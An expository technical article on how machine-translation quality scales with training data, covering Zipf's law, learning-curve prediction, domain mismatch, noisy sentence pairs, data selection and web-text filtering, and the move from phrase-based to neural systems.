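If V is 1 billion, ln V is 20.7 and each doubling of the training text adds 3.3 percentage points of coverage. A training text of 1 million phrases covers about 52% of new text, 2 million phrases cover 55%, and 1 billion cover 85%.

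Each doubling of the data produces the same gain because it brings in twice as many new phrases as the last doubling, but those phrases are half as common. For example, the thousand phrases ranked 1,001 to 2,000 by frequency make up the same share of running text as the million phrases ranked 1,000,001 to 2,000,000.

The choice of V makes surprisingly little difference. With 1 million phrases in the language, the gain would be 5 points per doubling, and with 1 trillion it would be 2.5. The other assumptions matter more:

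- Phrases turn up independently of each other. In real text they come in bursts, because a document about fishing quotas mentions them again and again.
- One occurrence is enough to learn a phrase's translation.
- Knowing one phrase is no help with any other.
- Quality rises in proportion to coverage, so that a constant gain in coverage shows up as a constant gain in score.
- Frequency falls exactly as 1/r, and the list of phrases ends at V. Coverage can't go above 100%, so the straight line has to end too, at around 21 billion phrases if V is 1 billion.

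The calculation also simplifies by treating every phrase up to rank R as seen and every rarer phrase as unseen. Using each phrase's actual probability of appearing instead raises the curve slightly and leaves its slope almost unchanged.

### How well the explanation fits real text

A constant gain depends on frequency falling as 1/r and not faster. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) analyses the faster case for a program that only memorises, so it is right about every item it has seen and wrong about every new one. If the frequency of the item at rank r falls as r^(−(1 + a)), with a greater than zero, the error falls as N^(−a/(1 + a)). This is a power law, so the gains shrink instead of staying constant. Hutter's formula does not apply when a is zero. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so frequencies proportional to 1/r can add up to 1 only if the list is finite, which is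 why the calculation above needs a finite V.

Single words do not follow the 1/r rule well enough. In *Extension of Zipf's Law to Words and Phrases*, Ha, Sicilia-Garcia and colleagues found that word frequencies in newspaper text followed it only for common words. In larger collections, frequencies drop below the rule's predictions from about rank 5,000. Phrases of one fixed length don't follow the rule either. Their frequency falls roughly as r^(−0.67) for English word pairs and as r^(−0.5) for triples. If frequency fell that slowly across the whole list of phrases, the gain per doubling would grow with the amount of text until new phrases began to run out.

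However, when Ha and colleagues ranked single words and phrases of up to five words together, frequency fell almost exactly in inverse proportion to rank from about rank 100 onwards, in both English and Mandarin. This is the ranking that matters for translation, because a phrase table also mixes phrases of different lengths.

The combined ranking counts the same words several times, since "the European Parliament" adds to the counts of three single words, two pairs and a triple. Williams, Lessard and colleagues (2014), in *Zipf's law holds for phrases, not words*, avoided this by cutting text into separate phrases. In effect, each gap between two words in a clause had a 50% chance of being cut. The resulting phrases had exponents close to 1 over seven to nine orders of magnitude in rank, in Wikipedia, the *New York Times*, Twitter and song lyrics. For single words in the same collections,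 the rule held over three or four orders of magnitude at best.

So the assumption about frequencies is reasonable. The assumption that learning one phrase does not help with another is harder to defend in general, although it is nearly true of a phrase table. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, proved a result equivalent to Hutter's and argued that the shape of a learning curve depends mainly on how often different situations occur, and less on the learner. This would support Turchi and colleagues' view that better estimation could not change the curve's shape. But Novikov also pointed out that the model leaves out generalisation.

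Other mechanisms can also produce these curves. Novikov showed that a mixture of fast and slow learners gives the same kind of power law as a mixture of common and rare situations, and that the two are hard to distinguish by measurement. A translation curve with the expected shape is therefore not strong evidence that Zipf's law is the cause.

For neural networks, the explanation may hold only for some tasks. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) analyses learning on artificial data built from grammar-like rules. When the rules have Zipf-like frequencies, classification error eventually falls as a power law with the exponent that Hutter found. The error in next-token prediction follows a power law even if all the rules are equally common, and Zipf-like frequencies do not change how fast it falls in the long run.

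### Predicting a learning curve before the data exist

A company that needed a translation system for its own documents could pay people to translate some of them as training data, but it had to set a budget before knowing how good the system would be. In *Prediction of Learning Curves in Machine Translation* (2012), Kolachina, Cancedda and colleagues tried to predict the whole learning curve in advance. They used 96 measured curves for Moses systems, covering 30 combinations of language pair and subject, from parliamentary debates to medical texts.

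They first needed a formula for the curve. They considered only formulas in which the score always rises, rises more slowly as the data grow, and stays below some ceiling. That ruled out a constant gain per doubling from the start. They compared six formulas and chose a power law with a ceiling:

BLEU = c − a × x^(−α)

where x is the number of sentence pairs and c is the ceiling. The choice was partly one of convenience. An exponential formula with one more parameter was slightly better at predicting the score at the largest size, with an average error of 0.7 BLEU points against 0.9.

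This formula and the constant gain that Turchi found are hard to tell apart over a short range. If α is 0.1, a gain of one point per doubling would still be about three quarters of a point after four more doublings. Kolachina and colleagues noted that instability in tuning, which sets the weights of a system's models, can alone change a score by about one point.

Kolachina and colleagues made predictions for two situations. In one, a company has text in each language but no translations apart from a small test set. They described each case by measurable features, such as how varied the vocabulary is, how well a language model predicts the test text, and how much word order differs between the languages. A linear model fitted to the other cases used these features to predict BLEU at 10,000, 75,000 and 500,000 sentence pairs, and they drew the curve through those three points. The typical error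 at 75,000 pairs was 6 BLEU points. Guessing the average of the other curves gave an error of 12, so the features helped, but an error of 6 is still large for someone planning a budget.

In the other situation, the company has already had a small sample translated. Kolachina and colleagues trained systems on parts of this sample, fitted the formula to their scores, and combined the result with the prediction from the features. The errors were much smaller:

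| Sizes of the training samples | Error at 75,000 pairs | Error at 500,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 | about 1.5 | 3.8 |
| 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

A company with 10,000 translated pairs could therefore predict its score at 75,000 pairs to within about 1.5 BLEU points. The error was more than twice as large at 500,000 pairs, between five and six doublings beyond the sample.

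Kolachina and colleagues also tended to overestimate BLEU for large amounts of data when they extrapolated curves from small samples alone, even though their formula allowed for shrinking gains. A straight line, which assumes a constant gain per doubling of the data, would usually overestimate it by more. If the Bristol curve also overestimates BLEU at that scale, a phrase-based system would need more than the estimated 10¹⁵ sentence pairs.

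## When adding text made translations worse

The Bristol researchers took their training text and test sentences from the same parliamentary proceedings, so each doubling added more of the kind of text the system had to translate. Developers who had run out of such text could only add other kinds of text, or text with errors. This usually helped less, and sometimes made the translations worse.

### Text from another domain

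Turchi, Goutte and Cristianini (2012), in *Learning Machine Translation from In-domain and Out-of-domain Data*, measured how much smaller the gain could be. They trained one phrase-based system on up to 18.3 million French–English sentence pairs from the websites of governments and international organisations, and another on up to 5 million Chinese–English pairs from United Nations documents. They drew several random samples of each size, ranging from 5% to 100% of the French–English corpus and from 1/512 to all of the Chinese–English one. They then tested each system on held-back sentences from its own corpus and on text from other sources.

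| Training text | Test text | BLEU gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English, UN | UN documents | 2.1 |
| Chinese–English, UN | Hong Kong parliamentary record, news | 0.6 |
| French–English, official websites | Official websites | 1.5 |
| French–English, official websites | European Medicines Agency | 1.1 |
| French–English, official websites | News | 0.6 |

Nearly all the curves were straight lines on a logarithmic axis, so each doubling of text from the wrong domain kept raising the score by about the same amount. For news, though, that gain was less than half the gain from text from the same source. The medicines documents were an exception because their sentences are short and repetitive. Turchi and colleagues calculated that, at 0.6 points per doubling, the Chinese system would need about 180 billion pairs of UN text to score as well on the Hong Kong record as it did on UN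 documents after training on 10,000 pairs.

A company translating its own documents usually has some suitable text already, and has to decide whether to add other people's. Lewis, Wendt and Bullock (2010), in *Achieving Domain Specificity in SMT without Overt Siloing*, studied this at Microsoft. More of the company's own text greatly improved translation. Cutting Microsoft's English–German training text from 7.6 million segments (sentences or fragments) to 500,000 lowered BLEU from 52.4 to 37.7, so each doubling of the text added about 3.7 points on average.

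They then compared systems trained on one company's past translations with systems trained on a large pool of text from that company, other companies and the web:

| Company and target language | Segments of its own | BLEU, own text only | BLEU, pooled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe, German | 165,000 | 36.4 | 31.0 |
| Adobe, Chinese | 80,000 | 33.1 | 28.4 |
| Anonymous company, Chinese | 174,000 | 34.8 | 32.7 |
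| Sybase, German | 160,000 | 50.2 | 50.9 |
| Adobe, Polish | 129,000 | 32.3 | 33.7 |
| Dell, Japanese | 172,000 | 40.9 | 42.4 |
| Anonymous company, Spanish | 790,000 | 52.1 | 54.3 |
| eBay, Spanish | 46,000 | 45.5 | 51.9 |

Pooling lowered the score in three of the eight cases, by as much as 5.4 points. For Sybase it made almost no difference, although the pool had about 70 times as much text. Lewis and colleagues suspected that companies with repetitive documents gained less from outside text, but had not yet measured this. They also warned that a system trained on a small, uniform collection is "brittle" and handles new vocabulary poorly, which a test on similar documents would not reveal.

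Adding outside text can make translations worse because a phrase table bases each translation's probability on its share of the phrase's occurrences. Suppose that "file" occurs 1,000 times in a software company's text, always translated as "Datei" (a computer file), and 9,000 times in added court records, always translated as "Akte" (a folder of papers). The probability of "Datei" falls from 1 to 0.1. A separate language model trained on the company's text and given a high weight can still favour "Datei". For Sybase, using a separate model in this way raised the pooled system's score from 48.8 to 50.9. But the pooled systems that scored lower than the company-only ones already had such language models.

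### Selecting sentences by cross-entropy difference

Builders could also search the outside text for sentences that resembled their own. The method that Moore and Lewis (2010) proposed in *Intelligent Selection of Language Model Training Data* uses cross-entropy, which measures how badly a language model predicts a sentence. For a sentence s of n words it is

H(s) = −(1/n) × [log₂ P(w₁) + log₂ P(w₂) + … + log₂ P(wₙ)]

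where each probability depends on the preceding words. A lower value means a better prediction, and perplexity is simply 2 to the power of H. The method has four steps:

1. Train a language model on the in-domain text.
2. Train another on a random sample of the general text, of about the same size.
3. Score each general sentence by its cross-entropy under the in-domain model minus its cross-entropy under the general model.
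4. Keep the sentences with the lowest scores, choosing the cutoff that gives the best predictions on held-back in-domain text.

Suppose the aim is to find parliamentary language in a newspaper archive, and one of the sentences is "Parliament rejected the amendment". With invented probabilities, the parliamentary model gives the four words 1/64, 1/64, 1/4 and 1/16. Its cross-entropy is (6 + 6 + 2 + 4)/4 = 4.5. The newspaper model gives them 1/1,024, 1/256, 1/4 and 1/1,024, for a cross-entropy of (10 + 8 + 2 + 10)/4 = 7.5. The score is 4.5 − 7.5 = −3. Two more invented sentences show why the subtraction matters:

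| Sentence | Parliamentary model | Newspaper model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament rejected the amendment | 4.5 | 7.5 | −3.0 |
| It was a surprise | 4.0 | 3.5 | +0.5 |
| The striker scored twice | 9.0 | 6.0 | +3.0 |

The parliamentary model on its own would rank "It was a surprise" first, because the sentence's words are common everywhere. Subtracting the newspaper model's cross-entropy corrects for this. When Moore and Lewis did not divide by the number of words, the method picked mostly very short sentences and did no better than random selection.

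Moore and Lewis applied the method to 3.4 billion tokens of news, with European Parliament speeches as the in-domain text. A language model trained on all the news had a perplexity of 135 on new speeches. Training on only the best-scoring 7% or so lowered the perplexity to 101, while training on random samples always raised it. Ranking the news by the in-domain model alone lowered it to 124 at best, using 36% of the news. They had not yet tried the selected text in a translation system.

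In *Domain Adaptation via Pseudo In-Domain Data Selection*, Axelrod, He and Gao (2011) selected training text for a system that translated Chinese–English conversations between travellers. They had 30,000 in-domain sentence pairs and 12 million general ones. They scored each general pair on how closely its Chinese and its English resembled travel conversation, then ranked the pairs by the sum of the two scores. A system trained on all 12 million pairs scored 40.5 BLEU. Systems trained on the best 35,000, 70,000 or 150,000 pairs all scored between 42.2 and 42.3, about 1.8 points better with about 1% of the text or less.

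The result is less secure than it looks, because the test had only 504 sentences and the selected text did no better than the full corpus on the separate set that Axelrod and colleagues used to set the system's weights. Scoring only the Chinese side, the variant closest to the original method, gave 39.1 to 40.2 on the test, slightly worse than using the full corpus. Builders could also give the in-domain text its own phrase table and add a second table, which scored 42.5 when the second table came from the full corpus and 43.2 when it came from the best 150,000 pairs. Most of the improvement was therefore available without discarding anything, although the smaller system needed far fewer computing resources to build and run.

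### Rare words in the discarded text

Because of Zipf's law, any such selection may discard the only example of a rare word that the system will need later. In Moore and Lewis's experiment, the full news archive lacked 20 of the 55,566 words in the test, and the best selection lacked 53. Correcting for this small loss raised the selected model's perplexity only from 100.7 to 101.9.

Haddow and Koehn (2012), in *Analysing the Effect of Out-of-Domain Data on SMT Systems*, tested the objection on translation itself, in eight language pairs. They started with 114,000 to 200,000 sentence pairs of news commentary or film subtitles and added parliamentary text, usually about ten times as much. The added text clearly improved the translation of rare words and may have made the translation of common words slightly worse. Rare words make up little of any text, so BLEU rose by an average of only 0.5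 for news commentary and 0.2 for subtitles. In each case, it fell in three of the eight language pairs.

The same experiments suggest a way to keep the rare words without making translations worse. Haddow and Koehn added phrases from the parliamentary text only if the in-domain phrase table lacked them, and left the existing probabilities unchanged. This scored higher than mixing all the text, by 0.5 points on news commentary and 0.4 on subtitles. Using the parliamentary text only to revise the probabilities of phrases already in the table generally lowered the score. The Bristol group had likewise concluded that the list of phrases mattered more than their exact probabilities.

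A selection method can also look for rare material directly. In *Does more data always yield better translations?*, Gascó, Rocha and colleagues (2012) selected sentences that contained infrequent word sequences. Their system, trained on less than 0.5% of the sentences, did better than one trained on all of them. Careless selection does lose rare material, but that doesn't show that a system needs all the text.

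### Faulty sentence pairs

Text from the right domain can still be faulty. In *The Impact of Sentence Alignment Errors on Phrase-Based Machine Translation Performance*, Goutte, Carpuat and Foster (2012) hand-checked 300 sentence pairs from each of several widely used collections. They estimated that the two sentences were not translations of each other in 1.2% of pairs in the European Parliament corpus and 13% of pairs in a large collection from official websites.

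One experiment took 8.2 million clean sentence pairs from the Canadian parliamentary record and shuffled the English sides of a growing share of them. BLEU fell from 37.6 to 37.3 with 30% of the pairs wrong, and was still 36.1 with 70% wrong. A phrase table can tolerate such errors because they are scattered. If 300 of a phrase's 1,000 occurrences are in mismatched pairs, the other 700 still support its correct translation, while the errors are spread over many different phrases. But if a phrase occurs only once and that pair is mismatched, the table has no correct example of it. A program that just looked up the most similar sentence in the training text, and so could not average over examples, lost 28% of its score when 30% of the pairs were wrong.

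Goutte and colleagues then removed exactly the pairs they had shuffled, more accurately than any real filter could. Until the noise was very high, this scored slightly lower than leaving the bad pairs in. The English sentences had been paired with the wrong French, but they were still good English, and filtering had also removed them from the language model's training text. When the researchers put them back there only, filtering no longer did any harm, and it helped once more than about 40% of the pairs were wrong.

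Neural systems turned out to be much less tolerant. Khayrallah and Koehn (2018), in *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, trained a neural and a phrase-based German–English system on the same clean text, about 83 million words in each language, and then added various kinds of bad text. These are the BLEU scores when the added text was as large as the clean text:

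| Added text | Neural | Phrase-based |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 24.0 |
| Mismatched sentence pairs | 25.3 | 23.4 |
| English sides with the words shuffled | 26.1 | 22.9 |
| German paired with French | 25.0 | 23.4 |
| German paired with a copy of itself | 3.2 | 21.1 |
| Raw web crawl | 17.3 | 25.2 |

German sentences copied untranslated onto the English side did by far the most harm. Adding 5% of them lowered the neural system's score from 27.2 to 17.6, and with 20% the system returned 60% of the test sentences in German, unchanged. This is probably because a neural network can learn copying as a general rule and apply it to any sentence, whereas a phrase table has to store every copied phrase as a separate entry that competes with the correct translations. English sentences copied onto the German side did almost no harm, since they never taught the system to produce German.

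Adding the same raw web crawl raised the phrase-based system's score by 1.2 points and lowered the neural system's by 9.9. In a sample of 200 sentence pairs from the crawl, Khayrallah and Koehn found that only 23% were acceptable and 4% were untranslated copies. If most of those copies were in German, they could account for much of the neural system's drop. More text, even noisy text, had nearly always helped phrase-based systems, but builders of neural systems had to clean it first.

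### Filtering web text for language models

Builders of large language models also start from web crawls and discard most of the text. One widely used dataset contains about 1% of the original text. As good text becomes scarce, builders have to choose between training on a small, clean collection several times and training on a larger, dirtier one once.

In *Repetition over Diversity*, Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026) compared training on repeated, filtered German text with training on a larger random sample. From 496 million web documents they selected the 5% that were coherent, informative and educational, about 28 billion tokens. They trained one model on this text 3.6 times over and another on 100 billion tokens of randomly chosen documents, so both processed the same total amount of text. Both models had 350 million parameters. The model trained on filtered text averaged 39.2 on six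 benchmarks, against 34.4 for the other. With one billion parameters, the lead was 5.1 points. At the smaller size, the filtered text still gave better results when both models were trained for twice as long.

Part of that lead may come from how well the filter matched the tests, since it favoured textbook-like writing and the largest gain, nine points, was on easy school science questions. Strict filtering was also not enough by itself. Another group's filtered collection, repeated 4.8 times, did worse than random documents. Aynetdinov and colleagues attributed this to the weaker models that had judged the text.

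Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) reached an apparently opposite result in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens of English and foreign-language web text, applied five filters that kept between 2% and 50% of it, and trained models on each version for as long as further training helped. The smallest models did better on filtered text. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did best on the unfiltered text, even when the test was predicting educational writing. Adding documents with their words in random order also helped, once a model was large enough and had trained for long enough.

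Bad text is probably less harmful here than in translation because a web page isn't paired with an answer that could be wrong. A mismatched sentence pair teaches a false translation, but a jumbled page still shows which words tend to appear together. Mohri and colleagues expected false statements, such as a wrong capital for France, to do real harm. In a small check on four subjects, they found that web pages supporting the correct answer outnumbered those contradicting it by more than ten to one.

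The two studies differ mainly in how much computation they used per token of available text. At their average length, the 496 million German documents contain roughly 390 billion tokens. The models trained on randomly chosen documents processed at most 200 billion, so they did not complete one pass. In the English study, a billion-parameter model needed about ten passes over a pool of 10 billion tokens before unfiltered text gave better results than filtered text, and the number of passes needed grew with the size of the pool. One would therefore expect filtering to give better results in the German experiment. For a full web crawl of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered text would overtake filtered text at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs. That figure is extrapolated from pools at least 24,000 times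 smaller, so it could be much too high or much too low.

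## The switch to neural translation and the earlier predictions

Between 2014 and 2016, neural networks replaced phrase tables in the leading translation systems. The new systems learned from the same kinds of parallel text as the old ones, and in some comparisons from exactly the same text. The switch therefore tested the Bristol group's view that translation systems needed more data rather than a better design.

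### Words as vectors

An n-gram model or a phrase table treats every word as a separate symbol, so its counts for "car" don't help with "lorry". A neural network represents each word as a vector (a list of numbers) and computes its predictions from the vectors, so words with similar vectors lead to similar predictions.

A very small network is enough to see how evidence spreads from one word to another. Suppose it predicts the next word w from the one word c before it. It gives every possible next word a score,

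s(w, c) = u_w · v_c

where v_c is the vector of the preceding word, u_w is a second vector for w as a prediction, and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. The probability of w is exp(s(w, c)) divided by the sum of the same quantity over the whole vocabulary.

When the training text contains "car stopped", training changes the vector for "stopped":

new u_stopped = old u_stopped + k × v_car

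Here k is a small number that shrinks as the prediction improves. The network uses the same u_stopped after every word, so the score of "stopped" after "lorry" changes too, by k × (v_car · v_lorry). With k = 0.1 and invented vectors of two numbers each, the changes are:

| Preceding word | Vector | Change in the score of "stopped" |
|---|---|---|
| car | (1.0, 0.2) | +0.104 |
| lorry | (0.9, 0.4) | +0.098 |
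| although | (−0.3, 0.9) | −0.012 |

An n-gram model would have added one to its count for "car stopped" and left "lorry stopped" as it was.

The vectors start out random. Training moves each word's vector towards the prediction vectors of the words that follow it. "Car" and "lorry" both come before words like "stopped" and "parked", so their vectors move in similar directions. "Lorry" has to occur often enough for this to happen, but it doesn't have to occur with every word that can follow it.

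Most neural translators also split rare words into pieces, so a word missing from the training text can still consist of familiar parts. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) gives the example of "choreographiertes", which was not in the training text. The neural system split it into "chore", "ograph" and "iertes" and correctly produced "choreographed", while a phrase-based system with the same overall BLEU score left it in German. Of the words missing from the training text, the neural system translated 60% correctly and the phrase-based system 53%. For words that had occurred once, the figures were 52% and 49%.

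Sharing evidence in this way can also produce mistakes. The neural system translated "einkesselte" (closed in on) as "stabbed", so its output said that the police had stabbed a man they had only surrounded. The phrase-based system again left the German word in place, which is no better as a translation but is easier to notice.

### A neural model inside a statistical system

Researchers first used neural networks as one component of a statistical translator. Devlin, Zbib and colleagues (2014), in *Fast and Robust Neural Network Joint Models for Statistical Machine Translation*, kept their system's stored translations and added a network to help choose among them. The network predicted each English word from the three English words before it and 11 words of the source sentence, centred on the word being translated. These 14 words and the predicted word form a sequence that almost never occurs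 twice, so counting such sequences would be useless. Instead, the network turned each of the 14 words into a vector of 192 numbers and made its prediction from those vectors.

Devlin and colleagues had about 10 million words of good parallel text for Arabic and 25 million for Chinese. They added their networks to a strong system, which they had refined over several years, and to a much simpler one:

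| System | Arabic–English BLEU | Chinese–English BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Simple system | 43.4 | 30.1 |
| Simple system with neural models | 49.7 | 32.2 |
| Strong system | 49.8 | 33.4 |
| Strong system with neural models | 52.8 | 34.7 |

Adding the neural models would have moved the simple Arabic system from tenth to first out of 11 in the 2012 NIST evaluation. These results came from using several networks together, and a single network gave between half and four fifths of the improvement.

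Getting the same gain of 6.3 BLEU points from more data would have taken about 79 times as much parallel text at Koehn's rate of one point per doubling, or nearly six times as much at Och's rate of 2.5 points per doubling. Devlin and colleagues also had 30 to 100 million words of UN documents and loosely matched text, but found that it gave almost no benefit.

### Translation by a single network

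The next systems had no phrase table. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) used one network to read an English sentence and condense it into 8,000 numbers, and a second to write a French sentence from those numbers, one word at a time. On the 2014 news test, a single pair of networks scored 30.6 BLEU, five pairs combined scored 34.8, and a phrase-based system scored 33.3.

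That phrase-based system was Moses with its default settings, according to *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014). It was not a strong system, and the best phrase-based system on the same test scored 37.0. However, the Moses system had a language model trained on extra French text, while the networks had only parallel text.

Condensing a whole sentence into a fixed number of values makes long sentences difficult. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept a separate vector for each source word instead. Before writing each French word, their network computes a weight for every source position and takes the weighted average of the vectors:

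c = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

Here h₁ to hₙ are the vectors for the source words, and the weights α add up to 1. A large weight means that the source word matters for the next French word. This mechanism, called attention, raised BLEU from 17.8 to 26.8 with the same text and about the same training time.

After longer training, the attention system reached 28.5, still well below the phrase-based system's 33.3, mainly because its vocabulary was limited to the 30,000 most common words of each language. On sentences made up entirely of those words, it scored 36.2, compared with 35.6 for the phrase-based system. Splitting rare words into pieces later solved most of this problem.

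Neural systems then won the field's annual competitions within two years (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023, *First Tragedy, then Parse*). The winning scores are poor evidence of how much the neural design alone helped, because some teams had also found new sources of training text. The University of Edinburgh's systems for the 2016 competition improved on their own neural baselines by 4.3 to 11.2 points, partly by training on machine-translated text (Sennrich, 2016, *Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16*).

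Google switched in 2016. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, asked people fluent in both languages to rate translations of 500 sentences for each language pair and direction, on a scale from 0 to 6:

| Direction | Phrase-based | Neural | Human translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 |
| English to French | 4.93 | 5.30 | 5.50 |
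| English to Chinese | 4.04 | 4.59 | 4.99 |
| Spanish to English | 4.87 | 5.19 | 5.37 |
| French to English | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.40 |
| Chinese to English | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 |

Google summarised this as a 60% reduction in translation errors, but the figure is the share of the gap between the old system and human translators that the new system closed. That share ranged from 58% to 87%. The test used fairly simple sentences without their context, so the ratings are weak evidence about translation quality for long or difficult documents.

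Google's network, trained on five million sentence pairs, scored 24.6 on the public English–German test. Wu and colleagues compared this with the phrase-based system of Buck, Heafield and van Ooyen, which scored 20.7. A large German language model had added half a point to that system's score, but the network still scored nearly four points higher.

### Both kinds of system on the same text

The fairest large comparison is by Junczys-Dowmunt, Dwojak and Hoang (2016), in *Is Neural Machine Translation Ready for Deployment?* They used only 11.4 million sentences of UN documents, each available in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish, to train a neural and a phrase-based system for each of the 30 translation directions. The phrase-based systems resembled those the UN was using for its own translations.

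The neural system matched or beat the phrase-based system in every translation direction except French to Spanish. The gains were 7 to 9 BLEU points when one of the languages was Chinese and were also large for Arabic, but they were often small between closely related languages. A phrase table already translates well between languages with similar word order, because it can string short phrases together, so a neural network has less room to improve on it.

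Junczys-Dowmunt and colleagues also tried hierarchical phrases, which store word order more flexibly because they contain gaps that other phrases can fill. For Chinese and English, hierarchical phrases gave less than half the improvement of the neural system. Results for the other languages were mixed.

Part of the neural advantage came from combining several saved versions of each network, which generally raised scores by up to two points. That could account for the whole lead where the two systems were close, but not for leads of 7 to 9 points.

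The neural systems trained on the same text as the phrase-based ones but used more computation. Each UN network trained for eight days on a graphics processor. One of the Bristol group's phrase-based systems had trained in less than two days on a single core of an ordinary processor, though on a much smaller corpus. Google used 96 graphics processors for six days to train a basic English–French network. Saphra and colleagues credit the spread of these processors with making neural translation practical, since some of the ideas were much older. In 1997, researchers described networks that encode one sentence and decode another, and by 2006, two years before the Bristol study, researchers had put a neural n-gram model into a statistical translator.

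### How much text a neural system needs

Neural systems won these comparisons with hundreds of millions of words. With little text, they seemed to do far worse. Koehn and Knowles trained both kinds of system to translate English into Spanish, starting with 1/1,024 of their parallel text and doubling the amount ten times:

| Words of parallel text | Neural BLEU | Phrase-based BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 1.6 | 16.4 |
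| 24.1 million | 25.7 | 24.7 |
| 385.7 million | 31.1 | 28.4 |

They estimate that the neural system overtook the phrase-based system at about 15 million words. Up to 24 million words, the neural system gained an average of 4.0 points per doubling and the phrase-based system 1.4. Over the last four doublings, the average gains fell to 1.4 and 0.9. At its slower, later rate, the phrase-based system would have needed about 7.5 times as much parallel text to match the neural system's final score. With a language model trained on 2 billion more words of Spanish, the phrase-based system scored 30.4, much closer to the neural system.

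When trained on the smallest sample, the network translated "A Republican strategy to counter the re-election of Obama" as a fluent Spanish phrase about a coordinating body and the announcement of self-determination. It had learned something about Spanish but almost nothing about how Spanish relates to English. The word for "strategy" appeared after the training text was doubled once, and the translation was correct after five doublings.

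Koehn and Knowles concluded that neural translation has a steeper learning curve than statistical translation, doing worse with little data and better with a lot. This looked like an ordinary trade-off in which a more powerful method needs more examples before it outperforms a weaker one.

Sennrich and Zhang (2019), in *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, suspected that the problem was the settings. Researchers had chosen them for large collections and then used them on small ones. Sennrich and Zhang took 159,000 German–English sentence pairs from TED talks, about 3.2 million English words, and halved the collection five times, down to 5,000 pairs. They began with a network much like Koehn and Knowles's and changed it step by step:

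| System | BLEU, 100,000 words | BLEU, 3.2 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 15.9 | 26.6 |
| Neural, original settings | 0.0 | 25.7 |
| With general improvements since then | 7.2 | 31.9 |
| With a smaller vocabulary of word pieces | 12.1 | not tested |
| With smaller batches | 12.4 | 32.0 |
| With much more dropout | 15.9 | 33.6 |
| With other settings tuned | 16.6 | 32.8 |

The smaller vocabulary, about 2,000 pieces instead of 14,000, splits words more finely, so each piece occurs more often and the network has more examples to learn its vector from. A batch is the amount of text the network processes before each adjustment, so smaller batches mean more frequent adjustments. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and here it also hid whole words. This keeps the network from relying on memorised sentences, a serious risk when there are only 5,000.

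The tuned neural system beat the phrase-based one at every size, including the smallest. If there was still a crossover, it was below 100,000 words. With the original settings and the same text, it was above 3.2 million. The new settings had therefore moved it by a factor of at least 32. (Sennrich and Zhang give Koehn and Knowles's crossover as more than 100 million words, which probably refers to the phrase-based system with the extra language model.)

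The neural system's lead at 100,000 words was only 0.7 points, and a score of 16.6 still means poor translations. Sennrich and Zhang also searched for better settings mainly for the neural system, although the phrase-based method had already been refined for more than a decade. But the neural settings also helped on text other than German, raising a Korean–English network's score from 2.9 to 10.4, compared with 6.6 for a phrase-based system.

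### Whose learning curve it is

Sennrich and Zhang measured learning curves for three systems on one task, using the same training text and the same test. Over the five doublings from 100,000 words to 3.2 million, the phrase-based system gained an average of 2.1 points per doubling, the untuned network 5.1 and the tuned network 3.2. Each rate applies to one system with one set of settings, so none of them is a general value of doubling the data for German–English translation.

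The untuned network has the steepest curve because it did worst with the least data, starting from zero. Most of what the task needed was more dropout and a smaller vocabulary, but someone who saw only that curve would conclude that it needed much more text. Even the tuned network's curve is not the best possible, because the settings that worked best on 100,000 words were not the best on 3.2 million.

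Large language models respond differently again to more parallel text. Slator's *LLM in Machine Translation Challenges* summarises a 2024 study of German–English translation with the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. A small amount of parallel text improved the model's translations, but more added little and sometimes made them worse. The model had already been trained on a lot of German and English, so it probably had less to learn from parallel text than a network trained from scratch.

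A measured curve therefore shows what at least one system can achieve with a given amount of text, but another system might do better with the same text. The curve also depends on the test. Koehn and Knowles trained systems on five kinds of text, such as laws, medical documents and the Koran, and tested each on the other four. The neural system scored lower than the phrase-based one in 17 of the 20 combinations, although the two scored similarly on text like their own training data. Neural vectors help a system generalise to new sentences of a familiar kind much more than to unfamiliar kinds of text.

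### Checking the 2008 predictions

Turchi and colleagues had expected that more flexible Markov models, which predict each word from a fixed number of others, would translate little better when trained on the same text. Devlin's network is such a model, and it helped raise BLEU by 3.0 points on a strong Arabic–English system and 6.3 on a simple one. The prediction was also too pessimistic about older methods. The strong system was already 6.4 points ahead of the simple one before Devlin and colleagues added their new networks, and less than a point of that lead came from an earlier neural language model. Much of the rest came from grammatical analysis and many small refinements.

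The expectation that new ways of estimating probabilities would bring only small gains also failed. Turchi and colleagues based it on their finding that noise in the probabilities did little harm. These were general probabilities, such as how often "file" means a computer file and how often a folder of papers. If the true shares are 60% and 40%, measuring them more accurately changes nothing, because the system still chooses the computer file. A network that uses the surrounding sentence can select the right meaning for that sentence. Turchi and colleagues were therefore probably correct in the narrower sense that more accurate versions of the same numbers would not help much, but their experiment could not measure the value of probabilities that take more context into account.

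The earlier predictions were more accurate about adding text from the same source. Koehn and Knowles's phrase-based system gained just 0.9 points per doubling at the largest data sizes, where 16 times as much text added only 3.7 points. Neural systems also gain less from each doubling as the data grows. Koehn and Knowles's neural system gained 1.4 points per doubling at those sizes, more than the phrase-based system but much less than it had gained on smaller amounts of text.

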